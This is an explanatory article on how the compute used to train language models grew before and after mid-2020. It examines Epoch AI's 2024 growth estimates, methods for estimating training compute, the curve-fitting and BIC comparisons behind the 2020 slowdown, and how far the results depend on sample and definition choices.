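# How fast the compute used to train language models grew before and after 2020

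## What was measured, and what the 9x figure refers to

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The largest models of early 2024 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. More compute has generally meant more capable models, so researchers track how fast it grows. In May 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*. They found that the compute used to train language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, had grown about 9x a year, faster than in AI as a whole. They also found that growth among the largest language models had slowed to about 5x a year around the middle of 2020.

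The 9x figure (9.5x before rounding, with a 90% interval of 7.4x to 12.2x) is an average for all notable language models from June 2017 to May 2024. It includes almost four years after the slowdown, so the two numbers don't mean that growth was 9x until 2020 and 5x since. The slowdown appears in a narrower sample, the language models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. Sevilla and Roldán give no growth rate for the years before the slowdown in their text or tables, though their other figures imply one far above 9x.

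Forecasters use such rates as a baseline for how large future models will be. Regulators need them because some laws, such as the EU AI Act, require reporting for models above a compute threshold. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) points out that such a threshold may have to rise with the trend to keep singling out the most advanced models.

### How researchers estimate training compute

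Developers seldom state how much compute a model took, so most of the numbers behind these trends are estimates. One way to get them is to count the operations from the design of the model, a method that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out in detail. A language model consists largely of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training tunes, and it takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer of the network it has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward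 pass did, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP and the total comes to 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the 3 × 10²³ in the 2024 report. The formula needs adjusting for some designs. In a "mixture of experts" model, for instance, each token passes through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part are counted.

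The other usual method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it reaches in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, works through the example of a 2020 OpenAI image model. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both the utilisation and the number format are assumptions. The number format is the precision of the arithmetic, and it determines which peak speed applies. Epoch AI usually has to guess the utilisation, so it prefers to count operations when it has enough detail.

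Such estimates are not very far off when a developer publishes the number of parameters and the amount of data. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compared different methods on a few papers and expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two. Epoch AI now sorts its entries into three grades of confidence, each with a 90% interval: a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI added these numerical ranges in June 2024, a month after the report; before that, the grades had only verbal definitions.

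GPT-4 belongs in the "Speculative" grade because OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it trained the model. Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP rests on second-hand reporting about the hardware and the length of the run. For Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI guessed how many chips Google had used and for how long, then separately estimated how much compute earlier models would have needed to match its test scores. The two estimates roughly agreed, at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Sevilla still allowed for an error of a factor of five.

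GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were the two largest models with estimates in the 2024 data, so the least certain estimates are at the end of the trend line, where an error changes the slope most. Random errors largely cancel out over many models, but secrecy can produce errors in one direction, which don't cancel out. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His remark was about models from 2026, not those in the 2024 data, but a secretive company's compute was just as difficult to estimate in 2024.

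Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run, because papers rarely report the trial runs in which developers test settings. Epoch AI dates a model by its public release, since outsiders often do not know when training began. The trends therefore describe published models. Sevilla told Filan that the models companies were testing internally might be two or even four times larger.

### The database and its samples

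The estimates come from a database of AI models that Epoch AI maintains. The 2024 report drew on 333 compute estimates for notable models from 2010 to May 2024, against 98 for 2010 to 2022 in the paper by Sevilla and colleagues. A model counted as notable if it met at least one of four criteria: more than 1,000 citations for the paper that introduced it, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance, or significant use. (Epoch AI has since changed the criteria, and Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page now asks for 5,000 citations.)

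Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, in its early 2024 version, describes the list of notable models as non-exhaustive, and many models on the list had no compute estimate. The data lean towards academic publications in English, which are easier to find and work from than closed commercial products. The gaps are greatest among large recent models. In April 2024 Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 86 that might exceed that level but whose developers had published too little to tell. Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora were among the models with unknown compute. The trend can therefore omit a leading commercial system but include a modest academic model with a good benchmark score.

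Epoch AI had only 21 training-compute estimates for notable language models from before June 2017, so the 9.5x trend starts in that month. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design that now dominates language modelling, in the same month.

Sevilla and Roldán drew several overlapping samples from this database. The broadest contains all notable models of any kind. The frontier sample contains models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, so the compute needed to qualify rises over time. The "top language models" sample applies the same top-ten rule to language models alone.

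Compute need not grow at the same rate in each of these samples. The trend for all notable models follows the middle of a group that includes both university projects and large companies' flagship models, while the frontier trend follows the models that used the most compute. If the biggest spenders scale up faster than everyone else, the frontier trend rises faster than the overall trend, as it did between 2010 and 2024.

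Language models, by contrast, started well below the frontier. According to Rahman and colleagues, the first models to pass 10²³ FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017. No language model reached a similar scale until 2020, when Google's Meena did, followed a few months later by GPT-3. A group that starts low can grow faster than the frontier while it catches up, because it can move onto chips and budgets of a size that others have already shown to be feasible. Once it has caught up, the top language models and the frontier are mostly the same models, so their growth rates have to converge. Sevilla and Roldán tentatively favour this explanation of the slowdown. It does not limit the growth of notable language models as a whole in the same way, because the smaller ones can keep catching up with the larger ones.

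### Reading the growth rates

Publications state growth in three different units, and converting between them takes one logarithm. If compute multiplies by a factor *g* each year, then

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Growth of 5x a year is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Growth of 9x is 0.95 orders of magnitude, or a doubling every 3.8 months. The gap looks modest in those units but compounds quickly: over four years 5x a year multiplies compute by 625, and 9x a year by 6,561.

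Sevilla and colleagues reported in 2022 that the compute used to train 36 language models from 2009 to 2022 had doubled every 4.8 months, or grown about 5.7x a year. This is well below 9.5x, but the two results do not contradict each other because their sample starts eight years sooner and ends two years sooner.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
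| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x | 3.7 months |
| Top language models | about mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x | 5.2 months |

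These are the headline rates in the Epoch AI report, with doubling times added. To get them, Sevilla and Roldán fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against release date. For the two rows that start partway through, the line changes slope at a break point they estimated from the data. The intervals come from refitting on random resamples of the models (the bootstrap). They are 90% intervals, except possibly in the last row, which Sevilla and Roldán label 90% in their text and 80% in their summary table. The row for frontier models since 2018 leaves out the two AlphaGo systems.

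Orders of magnitude, unlike yearly factors, add up across years, so they give a rough estimate of the rate missing from the report, the one for growth before June 2020. Sevilla and Roldán fitted a single constant rate to the top language models for the whole period from June 2017 and got almost exactly 10x a year, or one order of magnitude. Over nearly seven years that makes about 6.9 orders of magnitude. Growth of 5.0x a year from June 2020 onwards accounts for about 2.7 of them. That leaves 4.2 for the first three years, or 1.4 a year, which is a factor of roughly 25. This estimate combines two separate fits and is sensitive to the 5.0x figure. Using the ends of that figure's 3.1x to 7.3x interval instead gives anything from about 15x to about 45x a year.

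## The curve fits behind the 2020 slowdown

If the compute used to train the largest language models had grown at a constant rate from June 2017 to May 2024, its logarithm would have risen along a straight line. Sevilla and Roldán tested whether a line with a bend in it fits the data better by enough to justify the extra complexity. It does for the ten-largest sample, with the bend at June 2020. For notable language models as a whole, the straight line does better on this test.

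### The four curves

Each fit to the logarithm of compute picks the curve that makes the squared distances between curve and data as small as possible. With *C* for compute and *t* for the release date in years, the simple exponential is

log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *b* *t* + error

where the slope *b* is growth in orders of magnitude per year.

The kinked exponential has a second slope that takes over at a break date *τ*:

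log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *b* *t* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *τ*) + error

Before *τ*, the third term is zero and the slope is *b*. After *τ*, the slope is *b* + *d*, so a negative *d* means growth slows. The two lines meet at the break because the third term starts from zero there. The report's tables call this curve "discrete acceleration" even when growth slows. In the discontinuous exponential, the lines need not meet, so compute can jump up or down at the break.

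In the hyperbolic curve, the growth rate keeps rising, and compute approaches infinity at a finite date. The curve is still worth considering because compute grew much more slowly before 2010 than after, as it would if growth had accelerated smoothly over many decades.

Regression can solve for the slopes directly but not for the break date, so Sevilla and Roldán fit the curve at many possible dates and keep the one with the lowest score on the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). They also use the BIC to compare the curves. They exclude any date that leaves fewer than ten models on one side, because a segment fitted to only a few models could have an absurd slope.

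### Scoring the curves

A kinked line always fits at least as well as a straight one, since it can become straight by setting *d* to zero. Fit alone would therefore always favour the more complicated curve. The BIC charges for the complication. In the form given by *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026), it is

BIC = −2 ln *L* + *k* ln *n*

where *L* is the likelihood (how probable the data are under the fitted curve), *k* is the number of quantities estimated from the data, and *n* is the number of models in the sample. Lower is better. A closer fit reduces the first term, and each additional quantity adds ln *n* to the second. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, treats a difference below 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong. On an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, Lohn had found a margin of 32 in favour of a kinked line for the largest AI models of all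 kinds.

Sevilla and Roldán add two other checks. The first is a chi-squared test, which estimates how often an improvement in fit this large would occur by chance if growth had been constant. The second is ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into ten parts, fit each curve to nine of them, measure its squared error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. A curve that has fitted noise does badly on the held-out models. But if those models come from throughout the period, cross-validation measures how well a curve fills gaps and gives little evidence of how well it would forecast.

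They then repeat the fits on 1,000 bootstrap resamples, in which some models appear more than once and others not at all. They use the resamples to calculate the intervals and to count how often each of the other curves has a lower BIC than the simple one.

### Results for the largest language models

| Curve | Growth per year | Interval | BIC | Cross-validation error | Resamples in which it beats the simple curve |
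|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.96x throughout | 8.25x to 12.01x | 151.2 | 0.51 | – |
| Kinked | 5.04x after June 2020 | 3.14x to 7.26x | 136.3 | 0.42 | 98% |
| Discontinuous | 6.68x after June 2020 | 3.47x to 9.26x | 135.7 | 0.44 | 98% |
| Hyperbolic | always rising | – | 169.9 | 0.64 | 0% |

The kinked curve scores 14.9 points better than the simple one, well past Lohn's threshold for strong evidence, and has a lower cross-validation error. The errors are in squared orders of magnitude, the only unit that matches the spread of the data, so their square roots give the typical miss. The kinked curve is typically off by a factor of about 4.5, a modest improvement on the simple curve's factor of about 5.

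The date of the slowdown is much less certain than the slowdown itself. The interval for the break in the kinked curve runs from April 2019 to December 2021. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, near the middle of that interval, but the fit is also compatible with a change a year earlier or later.

The rate after the break is uncertain too, because the kinked and discontinuous curves are practically tied. The discontinuous one is ahead by 0.6 points on BIC, which is nothing on Lohn's scale, and slightly behind in cross-validation. Yet one puts recent growth at 5.0x a year and the other at 6.7x. Over four years that is the difference between multiplying compute by about 650 and by about 2,000. The discontinuous curve's interval also reaches 9.26x, not far below the simple curve's constant rate. Sevilla and Roldán summarise recent growth as 5x but accept that the evidence is consistent with up to 7x.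 (Epoch AI has since kept the 5x figure for growth from 2020 on, with an interval of 4x to 6x.)

The two rates differ because the language models released just after GPT-3 used less compute. When the lines no longer have to meet, the later one becomes steeper, which is possible only if it starts lower, so the jump in June 2020 must be downwards. In a list of models from Epoch AI's database, GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and no later language model on the list exceeded it until AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021. Models released in between, such as Google's mT5-XXL and Switch, took about 8 × 10²² FLOP each. A kinked line can't drop from the peak to these smaller models, so it flattens, while the discontinuous curve can drop and then climb faster. By the same reasoning, the discontinuous curve must also be steeper than the kinked one before the break.

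### How one rate can average two

Three well-known models show how a constant growth rate near 10x can describe a period when growth was never close to that. Their compute figures and release dates come from Epoch AI's list. The rates are calculated directly from individual models rather than by regression.

| From | To | Years | Compute multiplied by | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (June 2017, 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP) | GPT-3 (May 2020, 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) | 2.96 | 42,000 | 36x |
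| GPT-3 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023, 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 3.53 | 160 | 4.2x |
| Transformer | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6.48 | 6.8 million | 11x |

Compute rose by 4.6 orders of magnitude in the first three years and by 2.2 in the next three and a half, an average of 1.05 orders of magnitude a year, or 11x. A straight line fitted to all the data averages the fast and slow phases in much the same way. A forecaster who extended the 9x or 10x rate forward from 2024 would therefore be using a growth rate that the largest models had fallen below years before.

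The 36x is a poor estimate of growth before 2020 because it compares the original Transformer, a modest model even for its time, with GPT-3, which set a record. Starting instead from GNMT, a Google translation system of September 2016 that took 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, gives growth of less than 3x a year up to GPT-3. A growth rate based on single models depends almost entirely on which ones are chosen, and regression over many models reduces that problem without removing it.

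### Why the bend disappears in the full sample

For all notable language models since June 2017, the simple curve has the lowest BIC, at 682.7, and the lowest cross-validation error. The kinked curve has a BIC of 693.2, the hyperbolic 693.3 and the discontinuous 694.8. The kinked curve beats the simple one in only 23% of resamples.

The more flexible curves give erratic results here. The best fit with a kink places it in September 2019 and has compute growing 6.5x a year afterwards, with an interval from 1.5x to more than 11,000x. The best discontinuous fit has its break in November 2022 and growth of 71x a year from then on. These rates come from short segments containing a few scattered models, so they are not useful for estimating how compute grew.

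This is consistent with the result for the largest models. The full sample includes everything from small academic projects to GPT-4, and a typical model lies a factor of about 50 above or below the trend, compared with a factor of 5 for the top language models. With that much more scatter, the full sample can easily hide a change of slope that is clear among the top models.

A rough calculation shows that the simple curve would score better on the full sample of language models even if that sample had a bend as large as the one in the narrow sample of top models. Epoch AI links to its code but does not state how many language models went into either fit. The numbers can be recovered from the published scores. The BIC difference and the chi-squared result both depend on the same improvement in fit, so comparing them isolates the BIC penalty, which depends on the sample size. This gives about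 65 models in the narrow sample and about 170 in the full one. (The same calculation for notable models of every kind gives 333, which matches the number in the report.) It also shows that the kinked curve has three extra parameters, which carry a penalty of about 15 points in the full sample. In the narrow sample, the bend reduced the mean squared error by between 0.1 and 0.2. The same reduction in the full sample, where the error is close to 3, would improve the score by only 5 to 12 points, which is less than the penalty.

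So the full sample is weak evidence against a slowdown, and equally weak evidence for one.

### Weak points in the statistics

The chi-squared test makes the kink look more certain than it is. The report gives a probability of 5 in a million that constant growth would produce such an improvement by chance. That figure relies on a standard result about likelihoods that fails here, because a break date has no meaning if growth was constant. The search also picks the date at which the improvement is largest, and the largest of many chance improvements is bigger than a typical one. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) describes how the economist Richard Quandt ran into this problem. In 1958 he conjectured that the test statistic for a switch between two regression lines would follow an ordinary chi-squared distribution. Two years later, his simulations with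 20, 40 and 60 observations showed that its distribution changed with the sample size.

Part of the error cancels out. A kinked line has two more parameters than a straight one, the change of slope and the break date, and the usual BIC penalizes both. Sevilla and Roldán's scores include a penalty for three. The US National Cancer Institute offers the same stricter count, called BIC3, as an option in Joinpoint, its software for fitting kinked lines to trends in cancer rates. The institute's *Data Dependent Selection (DDS)* describes BIC3's penalty as harsher than the traditional one. With the usual count, the kinked curve would lead the simple one by about 19 points instead of 15.

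Searching for the best date for the kink does make a chance improvement more likely, but not by enough to explain the result. Before any penalty, the kink improves the fit to the top language models by about 27 points. If the date had been fixed in advance, chance alone would produce an improvement that large less than once in a million times. Even if the search had tried a hundred dates, each a separate opportunity for a fluke, the probability would stay below one in 10,000.

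That ceiling assumes that the models are independent, and some are not. Epoch AI's list has separate entries for Google's PaLM and for Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, three models that Google made by training PaLM further. Each entry lists roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all of it from PaLM's original training run. If the 2024 sample contained the same entries, the regression counted that run four times and had fewer than 65 independent observations.

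The 98% from the bootstrap also needs caution, because it is not the probability that growth slowed and the resampling seems biased towards curves with a break. In the full sample of language models, the discontinuous curve scores 12.1 points worse than the simple one on the actual data. That result lies outside the interval across the resamples, which runs from 10.4 points better to 10.3 worse. A likely reason is that a model drawn three times counts as three models that agree, so a flexible curve can fit clusters created by chance. The narrow sample probably has the same bias, though there the kink is also well ahead in the original data.

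The report labels its intervals inconsistently outside the summary table too. Its description of the method gives 80% for all of them, while the columns of the detailed tables give 90%. If the kinked curve's range of 3.1x to 7.3x is an 80% interval, the 90% interval would be roughly 2.8x to 8.2x, assuming a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale. Its upper end would be above the 7x that Sevilla and Roldán allow for, but below the simple curve's 10x.

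## How far the result depends on data and definitions

The growth rate since 2020 varies fairly little with the choice of models, but the rate before 2020 varies widely. Training compute for the largest language models grew by between about 5x and about 180x a year in the period leading up to GPT-3, depending on where the data begin and how the models are ranked.

### Starting in June 2017

Sevilla and Roldán began with the Transformer partly because it was a landmark, but it was also a low starting point. In Epoch AI's current list, Google's GNMT, from nine months earlier, used almost 900 times as much compute as the Transformer. No language model used more than GNMT until Facebook's RoBERTa in July 2019. Growth from GNMT to GPT-3 was only 2.9x a year because GNMT's compute was already so high.

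The GNMT figure is partly a guess. It matches a calculation in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which starts with 96 Nvidia K80 processors running for nine days at a third of their peak speed, or 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But the version Google put into production used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the first estimate by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100.

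The two ends of that range give growth of 2.1x and 3.9x a year up to GPT-3. Without any multiplier, growth is 7.3x. All three rates are well below the 15x to 45x that Sevilla and Roldán's fits imply for the three years before the slowdown.

Counting GNMT also makes it less clear that language models started behind the rest of AI. On the current list, four of the ten largest models of any kind in June 2017 were language models, and GNMT was the largest. The Transformer was not in the top ten. A year later, GNMT was the only language model left in the top ten, because new image classifiers and game-playing systems had pushed out the other three. By the end of May 2020, language models held six of the ten places. They therefore caught up between 2018 and 2020, having fallen behind only shortly before. The early Transformers were much further from the frontier than the best of the older language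 systems.

### Which models the ranking included

Sevilla and Roldán do not specify whether GNMT and other older models still counted when they ranked language models from June 2017 onwards. If the ranking started afresh that month, the first ten language models qualified automatically, however little compute they used. On the current list, those ten range from 3.2 × 10¹⁵ to 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. All 14 language models released before June 2018 would then qualify, compared with only three if the older models still counted.

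The choice strongly affects the growth rate. The rates below come from straight-line fits to models on the current list, up to and including GPT-3. They are only a rough guide to the 2024 result, because Epoch AI has since added and revised entries.

| Data begin in | Do models from before June 2017 count in the ranking? | Models that qualify | Growth per year up to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yes | 42 | 4.9x |
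| June 2017 | Yes | 26 | 40x |
| June 2017 | No | 41 | 180x |

Sevilla and Roldán probably counted the older models, because their fits imply growth of roughly 25x a year before the slowdown, which is much closer to 40x than to 180x.

When the data start in 2010, there seems to be no slowdown, because the single trend line before GPT-3 combines a slower period with a faster one. That line gives growth of 4.9x a year, compared with 5.0x after GPT-3. Among the 16 qualifying models from before June 2017, compute grew about 3.8x a year (90% interval 1.5x to 10x). Among the 26 from the next three years, it grew about 40x a year (interval roughly 20x to 80x). The slowdown in 2020 therefore looks like the end of a three-year burst rather than of a long period of very fast growth.

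### The AlphaGo estimates

The frontier that language models caught up with depends heavily on whether it includes two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and used most of the compute to simulate games for training data. Sevilla and Roldán left both systems out of their preferred frontier trend because they considered them untypical of modern machine learning and found that these two alone distorted the trend.

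Epoch AI has cut its compute estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues cited a comparison in which GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues still put both systems above 10²³ FLOP. Epoch's current list has AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times less than the 2022 comparison implies.

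The revision must have come after the 2024 report, since Sevilla and Roldán still treated the two systems as unusually large. Neither the list nor Epoch AI's changelog, which covers changes to the documentation, explains the revision. The new figures may count only the training of the network itself, not the simulated games.

With the old figures, language models reached 10²³ FLOP more than two years after the first model to do so, AlphaGo Zero. With the revised figures, the first was AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, in October 2019, and language models followed three months later.

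### The frontier's own slowdown around 2018

Growth among frontier models of all kinds had already slowed before language models caught up. Sevilla and Roldán fitted a kinked line and found that growth fell to 4.2x a year after January 2018 if they excluded the two AlphaGo systems, and to 3.3x (90% interval 2.8x to 4.1x) if they included them. The two systems are very high points just before the break, so including them makes the line steeper before it and flatter afterwards.

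Part of that gap comes from requiring the two fitted lines to meet at the break. If the fit allows a jump there, the later rate is 4.8x a year without the AlphaGo systems and 4.4x with them. Sevilla and Roldán settled on about 4x a year for recent growth but said they were not confident in that reading.

The evidence for this slowdown is strong by the BIC but weak by cross-validation. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kinked line beats the straight one by 21 points on the BIC, compared with 15 for the largest language models. But it lowers the prediction error on held-out models only from 0.53 to 0.51, a much smaller reduction than the kink in the language-model trend produced.

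The date of the slowdown is also uncertain. The interval for the frontier break runs from October 2016 to August 2019, and the interval for language models starts in April 2019. Because these overlap by a few months, a single slowdown could have affected both groups, though the best estimates are more than two years apart. The order matters for the explanation that language models slowed because they had caught up with the frontier. If the frontier slowed first, it was already growing at only about 4x a year when language models joined it in 2020.

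### Other definitions of the frontier

Changing how many of the largest models count as frontier models makes little difference to the results for models of all kinds. Sevilla and Roldán tried every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty, and frontier growth from 2010 to May 2024 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. At each cut-off, a curve with a break and a jump beat the straight line in every bootstrap resample. They published no equivalent check for language models alone, so it is not established that the language-model break would still appear with a top-five or top-twenty cut-off.

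Using a different kind of definition changes the result more. In their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as large if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7x a year (3.4x to 4.0x), compared with 5.3x under the top-ten rule. Sevilla and Roldán switched to the top-ten rule because it was simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute, and closer to what they meant by a frontier model.

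The rates probably differ because of how the two rules select models. The older threshold moves with the average model, so it should rise about as fast as the trend for all notable models, 4.1x a year. A top-ten ranking becomes more selective as models accumulate. The current list has exactly ten models from 2010 and 2011, so a ranking that begins in 2010 admits all of them. By 2022, with dozens of notable models a year, only the largest get in. The sample therefore shifts from typical models towards exceptionally large ones, which adds to the measured growth.

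Changes to the database can have a similar effect. Under Epoch AI's current rules, a model can count as notable if it cost more than $1 million to train, or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. The four criteria in the 2024 report did not include cost. Selecting models by cost partly selects them by compute, so new growth rates for notable models are not strictly comparable with the old ones. The top-ten samples should change less, since most models that large would qualify either way.

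### Earlier studies

Before 2024, published growth rates ranged from more than 10x a year to almost nothing. In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough detail for an estimate. Sevilla and colleagues counted 15. They ranged from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that popularised deep learning, to systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which OpenAI estimated had used more than 300,000 times as much compute.

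The blogger alexlyzhov (2021) argued in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it in 2018. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. To stay on OpenAI's trend line, a model would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

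AlphaGo Zero accounts for much of this contrast. It came near the end of OpenAI's trend and near the start of alexlyzhov's comparison, so a very high estimate for it makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. On Epoch AI's current figures, compute grew 4.2x a year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, compared with about 12x under OpenAI's estimate. The later stall also disappears on Epoch AI's figures, because GNMT then holds the record in early 2018. But compute still grew about 11x a year from AlexNet to GNMT, if OpenAI's multiplier for GNMT is right.

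In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that first popularised deep learning, and argued that such growth could not last long. If the two models were GPT-3 and AlexNet, compute grew 5.7x a year, half of OpenAI's rate. The period between them includes both the rapid growth OpenAI found and the stall alexlyzhov described.

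| Study | Sample | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known large models | 2012 to 2018 | 11.5x |
| alexlyzhov | Largest training runs | 2018 to 2021 | under 1.3x |
| Lohn and Musser | One model at each end | 2012 to 2020 | 5.7x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 notable models | 2010 to 2022 | 4.4x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 36 language models | 2009 to 2022 | 5.7x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | September 2015 to 2022 | 2.3x |

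Sevilla and colleagues tested how much of their disagreement with OpenAI came from the different periods studied. From September 2012 to December 2017, roughly OpenAI's period, the training compute of their 31 models doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. So a larger sample alone does not produce a slower trend. From December 2017 to February 2022, the doubling time was 4.5 months for all models and 8.7 months for the large-scale ones.

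"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022) gives two possible explanations for why it found slower growth than OpenAI had. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or companies started a separate line of very large models in late 2015 and OpenAI mixed the two groups together. The paper favors the second explanation, partly because a sharp increase in funding seemed to explain the large models. In 2024, Sevilla and Roldán instead described the frontier as a single trend that had slowed.

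The 2022 data also showed training compute growing at a similar rate for language models and other models. It doubled every 4.8 months for language models (95% interval 4.1 to 6.2), every 6.0 months for image models (5.1 to 7.4), and every 5.6 months for all models together. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that language had followed much the same pattern as the rest of the field. The 2022 paper alone therefore gave little reason to expect compute for language models to be growing twice as fast as for everything else.

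Lohn's 2023 study, the closest check on the frontier slowdown, also found slower growth after about 2017. It used models with at least 10% of the compute of the previous record holder. Sevilla and Roldán pointed out that this rule is vulnerable to outliers. If AlphaGo Zero took 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the threshold for later models was 2 × 10²² FLOP, and no other model on the current list reached that level until September 2019. A single estimate could therefore leave the sample almost empty for two years, just after growth supposedly slowed.

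Lohn reanalyzed Epoch AI's data, so this was not an independent replication. OpenAI collected its own data, and alexlyzhov added seven later models, according to Sevilla and colleagues. The shared GNMT calculation suggests that even these data are not fully separate from Epoch AI's estimates.

None of these studies tested for a break among language models alone, so the evidence for the mid-2020 slowdown comes from one analysis of one database. Epoch AI's later work offers partial checks. When Epoch AI studied what drives the growth in compute, it found similar growth rates for the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models, and similar results overall for start years from 2017 to 2019. When it compared Chinese models with those from elsewhere, the curve with the lowest BIC for the non-Chinese models had a break in December 2019, followed by growth of 4.3x a year. Epoch AI instead chose a line with no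 break, which gave growth of 4.8x a year.

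## Evidence from costs, chips and later models

The curve fits put the slowdown at around mid-2020 but do not explain it. Data on chips, budgets and individual models partly support the explanation that language models had caught up with the rest of AI. Growth of 4x to 5x a year predicted the training compute of the largest known models well until July 2025. Since then, no published estimate of a model's training compute has been high enough to match that trend.

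### Catching up with the frontier

A small field can grow quickly by using hardware that other people have already bought. On Nvidia V100 chips at 30% utilisation, training the original Transformer would have taken a little over two chip-days, and training GPT-3 about 96,000. A team can run a job a hundred times larger than the Transformer's on machines its company already owns, but a job a hundred times larger than GPT-3's would have taken more than 100,000 V100s for three months.

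Growth had to slow at some point. Sevilla and Roldán's fits imply that training compute grew roughly 25x a year before the break. Had that rate continued, the largest language model would have used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2023, ten times as much as the largest training run known three years later. The catch-up account therefore has to explain the timing of the slowdown.

Epoch AI's current list of models allows a rough estimate of how much of the growth before 2020 came from language models catching up with other models. In June 2017, the largest model outside language was a Google image-recognition system trained with 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 300 times as much as the Transformer. By May 2020, the record outside language was 50 times higher, and GPT-3 used 2.8 times as much compute as that. These three factors multiply to the 42,000-fold increase from the Transformer to GPT-3. On a logarithmic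 scale, closing the initial gap accounts for slightly more than half of that increase. Without the gap, the compute used to train language models would have grown about 5.3x a year, close to the rate after 2020.

This fits the catch-up account well only for the Transformer and its successors, because GNMT already held the training compute record for models of any kind.

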